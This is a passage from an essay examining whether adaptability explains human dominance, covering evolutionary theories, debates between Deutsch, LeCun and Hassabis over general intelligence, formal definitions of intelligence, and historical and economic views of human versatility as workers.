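The four explanations are also hard to separate. *Human dexterity and brains evolved hand in hand* found that primates with longer thumbs for their size tend to have larger brains, so a theory about hands is partly a theory about brains. *Transitions in cognitive evolution* says that mental abilities are so interrelated that it is difficult to tell which are basic. *Homo methodologicus and the origin of science and civilisation* observes that most accounts of human success offer a single cause, but then proposes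 one itself, calling the ability to develop complex methods the "key missing link".

### Different questions about the same species

Ben-Dor and Barkai argue that many theories of human evolution don't compete, because they answer different questions. They start from four questions that the biologist Niko Tinbergen asked about any trait: how it works, how it develops during an individual's life, what problem it solves, and how it evolved from earlier forms. For example, two theories about the large human brain could both be true. The theory that our ancestors saved energy by evolving a shorter gut is about how their bodies could support such a brain, while the cognitive niche theory is about what the brain was useful for.

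*Expanding the causal menu* also distinguishes between identifying a cause and identifying what changed. Every house fire needs oxygen, but an investigator wants to know who left the stove on. Similarly, people needed sophisticated minds to make bows and elaborate cave art, so those minds were a real cause. But if people had already had such minds for a long time, something else must explain why bows and art appeared when they did. An individual's ability to learn might likewise be a real cause of human dominance without explaining why people spread so widely only in the last 70,000 years or so.

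Ben-Dor and Barkai's main addition to Tinbergen's question about what problem a trait solves is to distinguish problems that arise once ("thresholds") from problems that keep growing ("gradients"). In the savanna hypothesis, for example, forest gave way to grassland and our ancestors adapted to it. The change in habitat might explain why they began to change. But the problem ended once they had adapted, so the change in habitat can't explain why their descendants kept changing for another two million years, during which brain volume roughly doubled.

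A permanent problem that never gets harder doesn't explain continued brain growth either. If each increase in brain size brings in the same amount of extra food but takes more energy to support than the one before, brains will grow only until the extra food no longer covers the extra energy. For growth to continue, the problem has to get harder, perhaps because solving it makes the next version worse.

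Their own explanation is declining prey size. Large mammals breed slowly, so hunters who prefer them can easily kill them faster than they reproduce. The next generation of hunters then has to live on smaller animals, which are faster and more scattered. A 3,000-kilogram elephant weighs as much as 150 gazelles of 20 kilograms each. Hunters who coordinate better, travel further and use lighter weapons do well, but they also further reduce the remaining large prey. This process mostly runs in one direction, and it ends when large animals are scarce and people turn to farming.

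In this account, adaptability and culture are "amplifiers". They help a lineage respond to whatever happens to it and keep the responses that work, but they don't determine the direction in which it evolves. Ben-Dor and Barkai argue that culture accumulates only in large, well-connected populations, and that theories of cumulative culture don't explain why populations become large and well connected. This is a fair criticism of some of those theories. But larger populations and better skills can reinforce each other, so culture can help create the conditions it needs, at least while there is new land or food to exploit.

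The prey-size theory does well on the five tests that Ben-Dor and Barkai set for a growing problem, such as whether researchers can measure it independently and where the energy for larger brains came from. But Ben-Dor and Barkai designed the tests themselves, and they judge each theory as if its premises were true. The premises of their own theory include the claim that hominins specialised in hunting large animals and were a main cause of the animals' decline. They accept that passing the tests shows only that a theory could work. They concede that the evidence from Olorgesailie fits both their theory and variability selection, because the animals there changed as the climate became less stable. A better test would be a place where prey shrank while the climate stayed stable, or where the climate became less stable but prey did not shrink.

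Even if smaller prey drove hominins to become cleverer and better equipped, adaptability could still explain how widely humans have spread. The hominins' descendants might then have used those abilities to settle the Arctic. The two theories conflict only if natural selection is also supposed to have favoured adaptability all along, as in variability selection.

### Rats, crows and wolves

Any test that counts against language or fire as the cause of human dominance should also apply to adaptability. If chimpanzees show that tools aren't enough for dominance, then rats, crows and wolves may show that adaptability isn't enough either.

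Rats, crows, ravens and wolves are all adaptable, but none of them controls its surroundings to anything like the degree that humans do. Rats eat almost anything and live in cities all over the world. Crows and ravens are inventive as a group, and *Brains, tools, innovation and biogeography in crows and ravens* reports that species of all sizes use tools or find new ways to feed. Wolves range widely, but people have exterminated them across much of the area they once occupied.

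A defender of the adaptability claim could reply that these animals aren't adaptable enough. That may be true, but unless the defender can say in advance how much is enough, the claim is hard to test, because the same reply could be made about any adaptable species that fails to dominate.

Rats, crows and wolves are also adaptable, but in a different way from people. City rats mostly live on what people build and throw away, and they reached many places on ships, so their worldwide range is partly evidence of human dominance, as the number of cattle is. A crow that invents a technique may pass it on to a few others, but crows don't seem to build on such inventions over many generations. Wolves can tolerate a cold valley, but people can also build heated homes there, fence the land and remove the wolves. Tolerating many environments may be enough for a species to spread widely, but control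 seems to require changing those environments and continually improving the methods for doing so.

### Only one dominant species

These explanations are hard to confirm because only one species has achieved human-style dominance. Any trait that only humans have will match that dominance perfectly, whether or not it contributed to it. *Homo sapiens* is the only living primate with a true chin, for instance, but nobody thinks chins made humans dominant. Language and cumulative culture are far more plausible causes, but mostly because we can see how they would help.

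People may also be biased in how they choose the candidates. *Transitions in cognitive evolution* warns that lists of major steps in the evolution of thought tend to favour whatever makes humans look special. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* questions whether human intelligence is unusual enough to need a unique explanation, noting that even communities of microbes can sense changes around them and coordinate a response.

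We also can't infer from the lack of a second dominant species that an adaptable species would almost never come to dominate. The first species to dominate would probably have made it harder for others to follow, by taking their land or killing them. But one success isn't enough to show that an adaptable species would usually come to dominate.

Researchers can partly get around this by testing the explanation in parts. Introduced birds can show whether inventive species settle more easily in new places. Ancient African sites can show whether people entered new habitats when their methods changed, and the Polar Inuit show what can happen when a group loses important tools. None of these cases reproduces the whole rise of humans, but each could have contradicted part of the adaptability claim. Such evidence can make the claim more or less plausible, but it probably can't show how much adaptability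 contributed to human dominance.

### Dominant, but for how long?

If success means lasting a long time, humans haven't yet shown much of it. Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, argues that people rate general intelligence so highly because they judge success by what it produces, such as technology and control over nature. This reasoning is also circular, and Klotz tries to avoid the problem by judging success by how long a lineage survives. Horseshoe crabs have lasted some 450 million years, about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*, without anything like general intelligence.

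Klotz also looks at mass extinctions. The one that ended the age of the dinosaurs killed about 76% of species, and the survivors tended to be small, to eat a variety of foods, or to shelter in burrows or water. Palaeontologists don't list brain size among the traits that helped. Among living mammals, larger-brained species are at greater risk of extinction, apparently because they breed slowly.

The most serious part of Klotz's argument is the "existential risk paradox", the idea that general intelligence may be the only survival strategy that leads a species to create threats to its own existence, such as nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. Humans took about 290,000 years to invent farming and only another 10,000 to invent nuclear weapons. Klotz thinks artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly the full range of human cognitive work, could have the same problem even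 if it shared human aims, because it too could change the world faster than it could foresee the results.

The comparison of lifespans is unfair to humans because it sets a single species against whole groups. No individual species of horseshoe crab has lasted 450 million years. The human line also goes back to the first life on Earth, like every other, so how long humans have lasted depends on where we start counting. Klotz acknowledges that the list is also biased towards groups that happened to survive, while many equally unintelligent ones died out.

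The mass extinctions are weak evidence too. No animal alive at the time had general intelligence, so we can't tell from them whether it helps a species survive. The risk to large-brained mammals today comes largely from human activity, so it partly reflects human dominance.

Persistence and dominance are different outcomes. Horseshoe crabs have lasted for hundreds of millions of years with little control over anything, while a species could take over the world and then destroy itself within a few centuries. Even if Klotz is right that general intelligence is dangerous to the species that has it, it could still have made humans dominant, and the danger arises largely from the power it gave them. Klotz accepts that humans are dominant now and that persistence isn't the only reasonable measure of success.

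Some of Klotz's evidence even favours adaptability, as distinct from intelligence. The animals that survived mass extinctions were often generalists in diet or habitat, and the trait that most consistently helped a group survive was a wide geographic range. Humans are generalists and have a wide range. Shea argues that this gives people a kind of "extinction immunity", since survivors elsewhere could eventually repopulate a continent that lost all its people. But this protection works best against local disasters. It would help much less against an engineered disease, because the travel and trade that let people share knowledge would also help spread it.

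## Are humans general, or only good at human tasks?

People often call human intelligence general because humans can learn to hunt seals, keep accounts or fly an aeroplane. But a list of tasks humans have mastered doesn't show how many they can't master. The physicist David Deutsch thinks people could in principle understand anything that can be understood. The AI researcher Yann LeCun thinks human generality is an illusion, and that people are only good at the narrow range of things they evolved to do.

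### Universal explainers

Deutsch's argument starts with computers. A pocket calculator can do only the sums its makers built into it, but a laptop can run almost any program, including one that imitates the calculator. Computer scientists call such a machine universal, because it can compute whatever any other computer can, given enough time and memory. Deutsch extended the idea to quantum computers. Barnum (2012), in a review of Deutsch's book *The Beginning of Infinity*, calls this a major and lasting contribution to science. Deutsch regards universality as a fact about physics. In an article for the Oxford Martin School, he argues that a computer could in principle imitate anything a physical object does, in as much detail as we like.

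Deutsch (2019), in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, argues that all thinking is computation, so a human brain can think anything an artificial mind could, limited only by speed and memory. He told Naval (2024), in *The Deutsch Files II*, that the same goes for aliens. Their computers might be faster than ours and have more memory, but they couldn't compute anything ours can't.

Deutsch follows the philosopher Karl Popper in thinking that people create knowledge by guessing at explanations and criticising the guesses. In Naval's interview *David Deutsch* (2023), he contrasts this with evolution. Bombardier beetles squirt boiling water at their enemies, an ability that could evolve gradually because even cold water deters enemies slightly and warm water deters them more. No species has evolved the ability to make a campfire, though many would benefit, because half a campfire is useless. A person,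 however, can imagine the finished fire before gathering any wood. Deutsch conjectures that a mind that can create explanations in this way can in principle explain anything, and he calls people "universal explainers".

Deutsch argues that if people can explain anything, they can also make anything that physics allows, once they know how. Suppose people could never turn a barren moon into farmland, however much they learned. In *The Beginning of Infinity*, he argues that whatever stopped them would be a law of nature or follow from one, so physics would forbid the farm. *David Deutsch's worldview*, a set of reader's notes on the book, describes human bodies as factories for "converting anything into anything that the laws of nature allow".

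Most of the difficulty of surviving in an environment is knowing how. In a passage that Eliason quotes, Deutsch writes that primeval Oxfordshire might kill him within hours. The woman who moves from the Kalahari to Greenland at thirty is a universal explainer, but she could still freeze to death before working out how to make a coat. Deutsch thinks people are able to find the knowledge they need, but that they could miss a solution or destroy themselves first.

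### Finite brains

An obvious objection is that brains have limited time and memory. Suppose a salesman wants the shortest route that visits every city on a list and returns home. With ten cities there are 181,440 possible routes, which a computer can check almost instantly. With thirty cities, a computer could still check every route in principle, but at a billion routes a second it would take about 140 trillion years.

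Deutsch replies that technology can make up for slow thinking and poor memory, as writing already does. Better ideas can help too. Mathematicians have found methods that solve most thirty-city problems quickly without checking every route. But some hard problems may have no shortcut, and a mind with more speed and memory would solve more of those.

A review of Deutsch's book on the website Fourmilab suggests that the tools people build to explain things might eventually include descendants far more intelligent than humans. This stretches the claim a long way, because parents whose daughter proves a theorem haven't proved it themselves and may not be able to follow the proof.

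The analogy between computing and explaining is also weak. A universal computer can run any program it is given, but that doesn't mean it could have written the program. A clerk with enough paper and time could carry out a chess program's instructions by hand and beat a grandmaster without understanding why any of the moves were good. Deutsch needs the further claim that the clerk could come to understand the moves, which is a conjecture about human creativity that computer science doesn't establish. The ability to explain might also come in degrees, in which case humans could be far better at it than chimpanzees and still not be universal.

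Human history also poses a problem for Deutsch, because people apparently had the necessary brains for hundreds of thousands of years but invented very little. He blames culture, arguing that early societies preserved their knowledge by training children not to try anything new. This is possible but hard to test, and small, scattered populations would also have produced few inventions. Deutsch accepts that population size matters but thinks it has never been the biggest factor, because ancient Athens was so inventive compared with the rest of the world.

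He also claims that nobody could imitate complex new behaviour, such as making a fire, without understanding what each part was for. But people who prepare bitter manioc faithfully repeat steps whose purpose they don't know, which suggests he is wrong.

### LeCun against Hassabis

In December 2025, LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he argued that the term really means human-level intelligence, which is highly specialised. He said humans are terrible at chess, for example, because they can't hold enough possible sequences of moves in memory.

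Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied publicly that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent in the kinds of problem it learns from. He called a system general if its basic design could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He thinks the human brain and today's large AI models come close to this. He found it amazing that brains evolved for hunting and gathering could have invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747.

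Hassabis's definition has the same weakness as Deutsch's argument, because a brain never has unlimited time or memory. But LeCun's examples don't show that humans are narrow. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he says that if people had general intelligence, a $30 gadget couldn't beat them at chess. This treats generality as being hard to beat at anything, but the word more often means being able to do many things reasonably well.

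The two men agree that machines can match people. LeCun says he has no doubt that machines will eventually be as intelligent as humans in all domains, but he mainly objects to calling the result general. In an earlier lecture, reported in Columbia Engineering's *Meta's Yann LeCun Asks How AIs Will Match and Exceed Human-Level Intelligence*, he pointed out that the only problems people can imagine are the ones they can imagine. This is a tautology, but a useful one, because people could be missing a great many problems without noticing.

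LeCun's own idea of intelligence is fairly close to what others mean by generality. The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* reports his view that real intelligence appears when someone solves a new problem without prior training. People do this across many kinds of work, so much of the dispute is about how wide that range must be to count as general.

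### Is Magnus Carlsen any good at chess?

LeCun and three co-authors made the case more fully in February 2026, in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They distinguish two reasons for calling humans general. Some people mean that an ordinary educated adult can do a wide range of things, such as walking, planning and thinking abstractly. Others mean that people can train for any task, whether medicine, plumbing or chess. Goldfeder and colleagues say that both claims are circular, because both define generality in human terms and then treat humans as the perfect example of it.

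Goldfeder and colleagues use Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, to test the idea that people can train for anything. Carlsen shows roughly how far human training in chess can go, yet a program that plays much better isn't particularly difficult to write. They conclude that he is good at chess only by human standards. They add that many animals can do things that people can't do well, such as navigating by echoes.

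They argue that evolution made people excellent at adapting, but only to the kinds of task that mattered for survival, and that people feel general because they can't perceive their own blind spots. In reply to Hassabis and to Elon Musk, who had agreed with him, they deny confusing two kinds of intelligence and say that humans have neither. Even if the brain is roughly a universal computer, which they think is far from obvious, its limited time, memory and attention restrict it to a tiny fraction of possible problems.

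Magnus Carlsen can't play chess as well as the best chess programs, which is good evidence that people can't train to do every task as well as it can be done. It is much weaker evidence that humans are narrow, because a generalist normally loses to a specialist at the specialist's own task. A raccoon is a generalist even though it would do badly on a koala's diet. Unlike a chess program, Carlsen can also hold a conversation or learn a new card game.

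The answer also depends on whether tools count as part of human ability. Human adaptability to the Arctic includes clothing and harpoons, so perhaps human ability at chess should include the programs people have written to play it. The comparison isn't perfect, because a hunter needs skill to use a harpoon, while someone following a chess program's advice only has to move the pieces. The program's success is evidence of its programmers' skill rather than its user's chess ability.

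It is harder to answer the charge that calling humans general is circular because we judge them by tasks they chose. Calculus and aviation didn't exist for most of human evolution, but people chose to take them up and may have ignored other pursuits that didn't suit their minds. A fairer test would use problems people didn't choose, such as Arctic winters, crop failures and new diseases. People have solved many of these, though often slowly and after many deaths, but the record doesn't show that they could solve every such problem.

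Some philosophers accept humans as the standard. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* summarises an article by Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues, who argue that we can recognise clear cases of general intelligence without an exact boundary. Humans are a clear case, while a pocket calculator isn't, however good it is at arithmetic. Goldfeder and colleagues would presumably call this circular too. But a person can do more than a calculator on almost any varied list of tasks, so we can see the difference without treating humans as the ideal.

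### Judging minds by how fast they adapt

Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI as a goal with "superhuman adaptable intelligence". Such a system could learn to outdo people at anything they can do, and could also learn useful tasks that they can't. Goldfeder and colleagues would judge it by how quickly it learns new skills, since the list of possible skills is endless and they think it is hopeless to test each one separately.

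Goldfeder and colleagues don't expect a single system to be best at everything. Training on several tasks can improve performance when the tasks have something in common, but it can reduce performance when they compete for the same capacity. Some large AI models already deal with this by sending different queries to different parts of the network. They therefore expect that a system built only to predict how proteins fold will usually do that better than one that also has to fold laundry.

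Speed of learning is a sensible measure and close to the ordinary meaning of adaptability, but the result depends on which tasks count and how much. Suppose one system learns bookkeeping in an hour and welding in 100 hours, while another learns either in ten hours. If the two tasks count equally, the first system averages 50.5 hours and the second is much faster. If bookkeeping gets 95% of the weight, the first averages about six hours and is faster.

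Goldfeder and colleagues count tasks outside human abilities only if they have "utility". They don't define the term and say the choice of definition makes little difference to their argument, though it would greatly affect any actual ranking. Their proposal also still partly measures systems against humans, which they object to, since a system must outperform people at human tasks to qualify.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

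Goldfeder and colleagues argue that no intelligence could be fully general, citing the "no free lunch" theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. Roughly, the theorem is that all methods of searching for a solution do equally well when averaged over every possible problem. A related result is that no learning method beats any other, on average, at predicting cases it hasn't seen.

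Suppose a forager checks a spring every morning and records whether it is wet or dry. There are 1,024 possible records for ten mornings. If the first nine mornings were all wet, only two of those records are still possible, one ending in a wet morning and one in a dry morning. If every record is equally likely, the tenth morning is as likely to be dry as wet. The same is true after any other run of nine mornings, so a forager who learns from experience predicts the tenth no better than one who tosses a coin.

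The theorem's mathematics is correct, but it gives all 1,024 records equal weight. Most of them describe springs that switch between wet and dry almost at random, and the forager may never come across one. Real springs depend on rainfall and rock, and usually stay much as they were the day before. If a spring changes on only one morning in ten, a forager who always predicts no change will be right 90% of the time.

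LeCun takes the theorem to mean that any system can learn only a small number of tasks efficiently. He connects this with the fact that, by any measure of complexity, almost everything is random. For example, of all the strings of ones and zeros of a given length, any one compression method can shorten fewer than one in a thousand by more than ten digits. The rest have too little pattern for it to exploit.

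The theorem is a good argument that no mind can solve every possible problem. It doesn't show that humans are narrow compared with other minds, because no mind can learn a pattern that isn't there. It also leaves open the more useful question of how many problems humans can handle among those that actually come up and have learnable patterns.

Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that a system with finite energy would have almost none for each task if it tried to learn infinitely many. But learning one task often helps with the next. Suppose that a trade takes 1,000 hours to learn, of which 800 go on reading, arithmetic and other skills that every trade uses. Ten trades would then take 2,800 hours instead of 10,000. How many tasks a finite mind can learn depends a great deal on how much they have in common.

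### Two definitions of intelligence

Counting all problems equally tells us so little that a measure of general intelligence has to weight some problems more than others. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter made the best-known attempt in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They collected definitions from psychologists, many of which mention adapting to new situations, and condensed them into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

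In their framework, an agent repeatedly chooses an action, then receives an observation and a reward. One of their examples is a game in which a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins the best guess is always one. If the coins are biased, a good player notices and changes strategy. Legg and Hutter treat each such game or problem as an environment, and define the agent's universal intelligence as:

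Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

π is the agent and μ is an environment. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect there, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length, in binary digits, of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simple environments have a low K. We multiply the two parts for each environment, then add up the results (Σ) over every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.

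Each extra digit in the description halves an environment's weight. Suppose there are just three environments, with descriptions of 3, 5 and 10 digits. Their weights are 1/8, 1/32 and 1/1,024. A specialist that scores 1 in the most complex environment and 0 in the others has a weighted total of about 0.001. A generalist that scores 0.5 in the two simpler environments and 0.1 in the complex one has a total of about 0.078, about 80 times as much.

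By this measure, Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, has very little intelligence. Legg and Hutter note that Kasparov would still be a strong player if the rules changed, while Deep Blue would be useless until engineers reworked it. They rank it below a very simple program that keeps a table of which actions have worked well.

Legg and Hutter base the weights on Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, though a more complicated formula fits those four numbers equally well and gives 58 next. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports relating intelligence to performance in many environments but rejects this use of Occam's razor. The choice of weights matters because the environments with the shortest descriptions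 may have little to do with finding food or curing disease.

We also can't use the measure to determine how general humans are. No program can calculate K exactly for every environment, and Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that the definition is hard to turn into a practical test. Legg and Hutter suspect that people might not score especially well, since much of the brain specialises in processing information from the human senses. AIXI, a theoretical agent that always chooses the action with the best expected result, has the highest possible score, but nobody could build it.

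Goldfeder and colleagues reject the definition. They argue that no finite system could do well across so many environments, and that the definition stresses ability over adaptability. The first objection would matter more if the definition required a high score, but a scale can be useful even if nobody reaches the top. The second seems overstated, because the agent doesn't know in advance which environment it is in. It usually has to learn to do well, and it loses reward while it learns.

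The AI researcher François Chollet puts more weight on learning. He defines intelligence, in a passage quoted by Goldfeder and colleagues, as "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a stated range of tasks, taking into account what a system already knew, how much experience it had and how difficult it was to generalise from that experience. If two students get the same mark in a Polish exam, the one who studied for 50 hours has learned more efficiently than the one who studied for 500, unless the first already spoke Czech. A system gets less credit if it performs well only because its makers supplied the answers or because it has had a huge amount of practice.

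Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence and Chollet's can rank the same systems differently. A machine with a lot of built-in knowledge could score highly on Legg and Hutter's measure, which counts only the rewards it earns, while Chollet would discount that knowledge. His approach also suits comparing a newborn with an adult, because the newborn has almost no skills but can acquire many.

Chollet defines generality over the range of human tasks and concedes that this makes human intelligence "general" only in a limited sense. Goldfeder and colleagues call that a contradiction in terms. It seems to me more like a question of labelling, since a claim about generality can be clear if we state the range of tasks it covers.

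### The generality that dominance needs

The claim that adaptability made humans dominant can be true even if people are not universal explainers and do badly in some environments that a computer could simulate. Humans compete with other species over land and food, and they have never lost either by being bad at patternless puzzles. They also don't need to be the best at any one task. Bats use echoes better than people do, but this doesn't protect them when people seal up the roof where they roost.

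The claim does require humans to be capable across the tasks that matter in this world, including tasks that played no part in their evolution. If humans could handle only the problems their ancestors faced, they would not have survived new habitats and new diseases for long. There is strong evidence for this breadth, because humans can do things their ancestors never needed to do to survive. Deutsch points out in the Oxford Martin School article that the human brain is the only kind of object that can get itself into space and back unharmed, or cool things to a billionth of a degree above absolute zero.

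Goldfeder and colleagues could reply that people manage such feats by combining abilities that did evolve, such as planning, talking and handling objects. That is probably true, but it supports the case that humans are general in the relevant sense, because it means a limited set of evolved abilities can be combined to do things very different from the tasks they evolved for.

This kind of generality is also relative. Humans needed to be much more general than their rivals, but Goldfeder and colleagues are right that this doesn't mean they are anywhere near the limit. Deutsch may be correct that other minds could differ from ours only in speed and memory, but those differences alone could let another mind learn many useful things that people would never have time to learn.

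## In what sense is a human a universal labourer?

The economic step of the argument is that human adaptability lets someone put a person to almost any use. Whether this is true depends on which tasks count, how well the person has to do them, and how much time and money preparing the person for them takes. For example, almost any baby could have grown up to be a welder, but that doesn't help an employer who needs a welder within days.

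### Skills as sets of tasks

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the economist Pascual Restrepo describes versatility by treating a skill as the set of tasks its holder can do. If Ω is the set of all useful tasks, people with skill s can do the tasks in Ω(s), a subset of Ω. At one extreme, each skill fits a single task, so a baker can only bake. At the other, Ω(s) = Ω, so everyone has the same universal skill and can do every task.

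The number of people with each skill then limits how much work they can do:

Σ L(ω) ≤ H(s)

H(s) is the number of people with skill s, L(ω) is the labour used in task ω, and the sum runs over all the tasks in Ω(s). In other words, people can divide their time freely among the tasks they know, but they can't work on other tasks.

Suppose a village has 100 workers and four tasks: farming, building, weaving and nursing. If each task needs its own skill and 25 people have each skill, only 25 people can farm, even when the harvest is rotting in the fields. If everyone has the universal skill, 85 people can farm this month and 60 can build next month after a storm. The village has the same amount of labour in both cases, but only in the second can it reallocate labour between tasks when needs change.

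Restrepo studies wages and growth once computers can do all the work, so he keeps human skills simple. He assumes that no task belongs to more than one skill and that everyone who can do a task does the same amount of it per hour.

Different workers' skills can overlap, as when a surgeon can also sweep a floor. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, assume that skills are nested, so that more expert workers can do everything that less expert workers can, and more. This is a simplification, as they acknowledge, because a patent lawyer usually can't lay bricks.

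Output per hour also varies a lot. The economist Adam Smith gave an example in his lectures, included in the notes to AdamSmithWorks' *Of the Principle which gives Occasion to the Division of Labour*. A country blacksmith who wasn't used to making nails could make three or four hundred bad ones in a day of hard work, while a boy who was used to it could easily make two thousand good ones. Both can make nails, so they would be equal in Restrepo's model.

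The model also leaves out training, since people in it either have a skill or don't. It leaves out tools, though a carpenter can't do much without a saw. Some tasks need more strength than many people have. And people may refuse a job they can do because it is dangerous, disgusting or far from home.

We could include all of this by defining versatility relative to a budget. Let U(B) be the share of tasks that a given person could learn to do to an ordinary standard, and would agree to do, at a total cost of at most B. The cost includes teaching, equipment, lost working time and any extra pay needed to persuade the person. A universal labourer is then someone whose U(B) is close to 1 even when B is modest.

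To illustrate with invented numbers, an average adult might be able to do 20% of a city's jobs after a week's training and 70% after four years. A newborn could do none of them after a week, but perhaps 95% after 25 years. By this definition the newborn has the wider range, though the adult is far more useful at short notice.

"Almost any task" refers to the tasks a person could take up from where they are now, each considered separately. It doesn't mean that one person could take up almost all of them. A child might become a surgeon or a concert violinist, but probably won't have time to become both.

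### Aristotle's hand

The idea that humans are versatile workers goes back at least to Aristotle, though he wasn't making an economic argument. In *Parts of Animals*, he answers people who complained that humans are badly made because they are barefoot, naked and unarmed. Other animals, he says, have only one means of defence each and can never take it off, as if they had to sleep in their sandals, whereas a human can pick up a weapon and put it down again. He calls the hand "talon, hoof, and horn, at will" (in the translation in *The Complete Aristotle*), because it can hold a tool that does the work of each.

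Aristotle also disagreed with the earlier philosopher Anaxagoras, who thought having hands made humans the most intelligent animal. Aristotle thought nature had given hands to the animal clever enough to use them. Nobody needs to appeal to nature's intentions now, and the link between long thumbs and large brains in primates suggests that hands and intelligence may have evolved together. But Aristotle was surely right that how many things a hand can do depends on the mind that controls it.

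In *Politics*, Aristotle takes nearly the opposite view of tools. He says that a tool works best when it is made for a single use, and that nature doesn't behave like the smith who makes the "Delphian knife" for many uses. He says this to argue that nature intended women and slaves for different roles, which is a poor argument. His point about tools, though, is the familiar one that specialists tend to outperform generalists.

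A few pages later, Aristotle divides tools into lifeless ones, such as a ship's rudder, and living ones, such as the lookout. He writes that if a shuttle could weave by itself and a plectrum could play the lyre, master craftsmen wouldn't need servants and masters wouldn't need slaves. He uses this example to defend slavery, arguing that households had to own people because tools couldn't work by themselves.

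Each of the machines Aristotle imagines does one job. To replace a servant who wove in the morning and cooked in the afternoon, a household would have needed a self-moving loom, a self-moving stove and something to carry the cloth between rooms. Even a "living tool" needed training, and Aristotle mentions a man in Syracuse who charged to teach slaves their ordinary duties.

### Smith's porter and Marx's printer

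Smith was the first of these writers to make human versatility part of an economic theory. In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), he argued that people specialise because they can exchange what they make for what they need. He thought that differences in talent were mostly a result of specialisation rather than its cause. A philosopher and a street porter, he wrote, were perhaps very much alike until they were six or eight, and then became different because they did different things all day.

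Later in the book, in a discussion extracted as *Education of Workers*, Smith worries about what this does to people. He says that someone who spends a lifetime on a few simple operations never has to solve a problem and so loses the habit of trying. Such a worker, he thinks, usually ends up about "as stupid and ignorant" as a person can be, and the worker's body also becomes unable to work with vigour at any other trade.

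Smith contrasts this with societies of hunters and herders, where each person does many kinds of work and has to keep inventing ways round difficulties. Occupations vary little across such a society, because everyone does much the same things. In a commercial society each worker does very few kinds of work, but the range of occupations is almost infinite.

Smith thought the division of labour made nations rich, and he was not arguing against it here. The passage comes from a discussion of what governments should pay for, and his remedy is cheap parish schools. Children would learn to read, write and do accounts before they started work. He also wanted to replace their smattering of Latin with some geometry and mechanics, because nearly every trade uses them. Such schooling would also make it easier to change trades, although Smith was more concerned with workers' minds and their conduct as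 citizens.

Smith offers no measurements to show that minds are dulled, and he exaggerates how versatile people are in simpler societies. *How Allocating Work Aided Our Evolutionary Success*, an anthropologist's article in Sapiens, reports that no one among the Batek, foragers in Malaysia, fully masters both hunting and gathering. Men mostly hunt the harder game and women mostly gather, though men often collect rattan and women sometimes smoke bamboo rats out of their hiding places. The Batek told the anthropologist, then a fit man in his thirties, that he was incompetent at gathering, and they assumed he would fail at hunting.

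Karl Marx took up Smith's complaint ninety years later in *Capital Volume One* but drew a different conclusion. He argued that modern industry keeps changing its methods, which forces people out of one kind of work and into another, so it needs "universal mobility of the labourer". But factory owners also save money by keeping each worker on one trivial operation, which leaves the worker unfit for other work.

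His example is the London printing trade. Apprentices used to move from easy work to harder work until they were fully trained printers, and all of them had to be able to read. After the printing machine arrived, boys from about 11 to 17 spent up to 16 hours a day laying sheets under it or taking them away. Many couldn't read, and at about 17 they were too old for the job and had learned nothing that would get them another.

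Marx thought this contradiction would help bring down capitalism. Society would have to replace the narrow "detail-worker" with a person "fit for a variety of labours", and once the working class took power, its schools would teach the theory and practice of many trades. He predicted and demanded this change, but didn't claim that the workers of his own day were already universal.

He does cite one man who was nearly a universal labourer. A French printer who had worked in California wrote on his return that he had once been sure he could do nothing but print. Mining didn't pay well enough, so he became a typographer, a slater and a plumber, among other things, and he felt "less of a mollusk and more of a man". The letter is charming but weak evidence. A man who crosses an ocean to look for gold is probably more adaptable than most, employers in a gold-rush town couldn't be choosy, and one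 of the jobs he lists, typography, was his old trade.

### What it costs an adult to change

Better evidence comes from Denmark. *Changing Tracks* (Humlum, Munch and Plato, 2025) studied people who had physical accidents at work. This is close to a natural experiment, because accidents happen partly at random and can suddenly leave someone unable to do their old job. Some of the injured workers then took a bachelor's degree, which moved them from disability benefits into full-time work, and they ended up earning 25% more than before the injury.

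An earlier version of the study by Humlum and colleagues (2023) reports that without higher education, such workers ended up entirely on disability benefits. It estimates that retraining subsidies paid for themselves four times over, and that too few people retrained, especially in middle age.

So adults can change a great deal, but these programmes took three to four years. Humlum told the American Economic Association that they are "not short or cheap". Danish students pay almost no tuition, and the injured workers received a basic income while they studied, but few countries offer a miner with a family that much help.

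People also didn't choose their new careers from the whole range of jobs. They tended to pick degrees that built on what they already knew, and the rules made some changes much easier than others. According to a summary in the newsletter plausiblyexog (2023), a trained carpenter could go straight into a degree in construction architecture, while a landscape gardener needed three more years of school first. Retraining would therefore take the gardener six or seven years and the carpenter three or four, though they may have been equally able to learn.

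Even if a degree raised pay by a quarter, a healthy carpenter would have had to give up several years of good wages to study, and an injured one had much less to lose. That is probably why these people hadn't taken a degree before they were hurt. A worker's versatility can therefore go unused for a whole career because the old job pays well enough.

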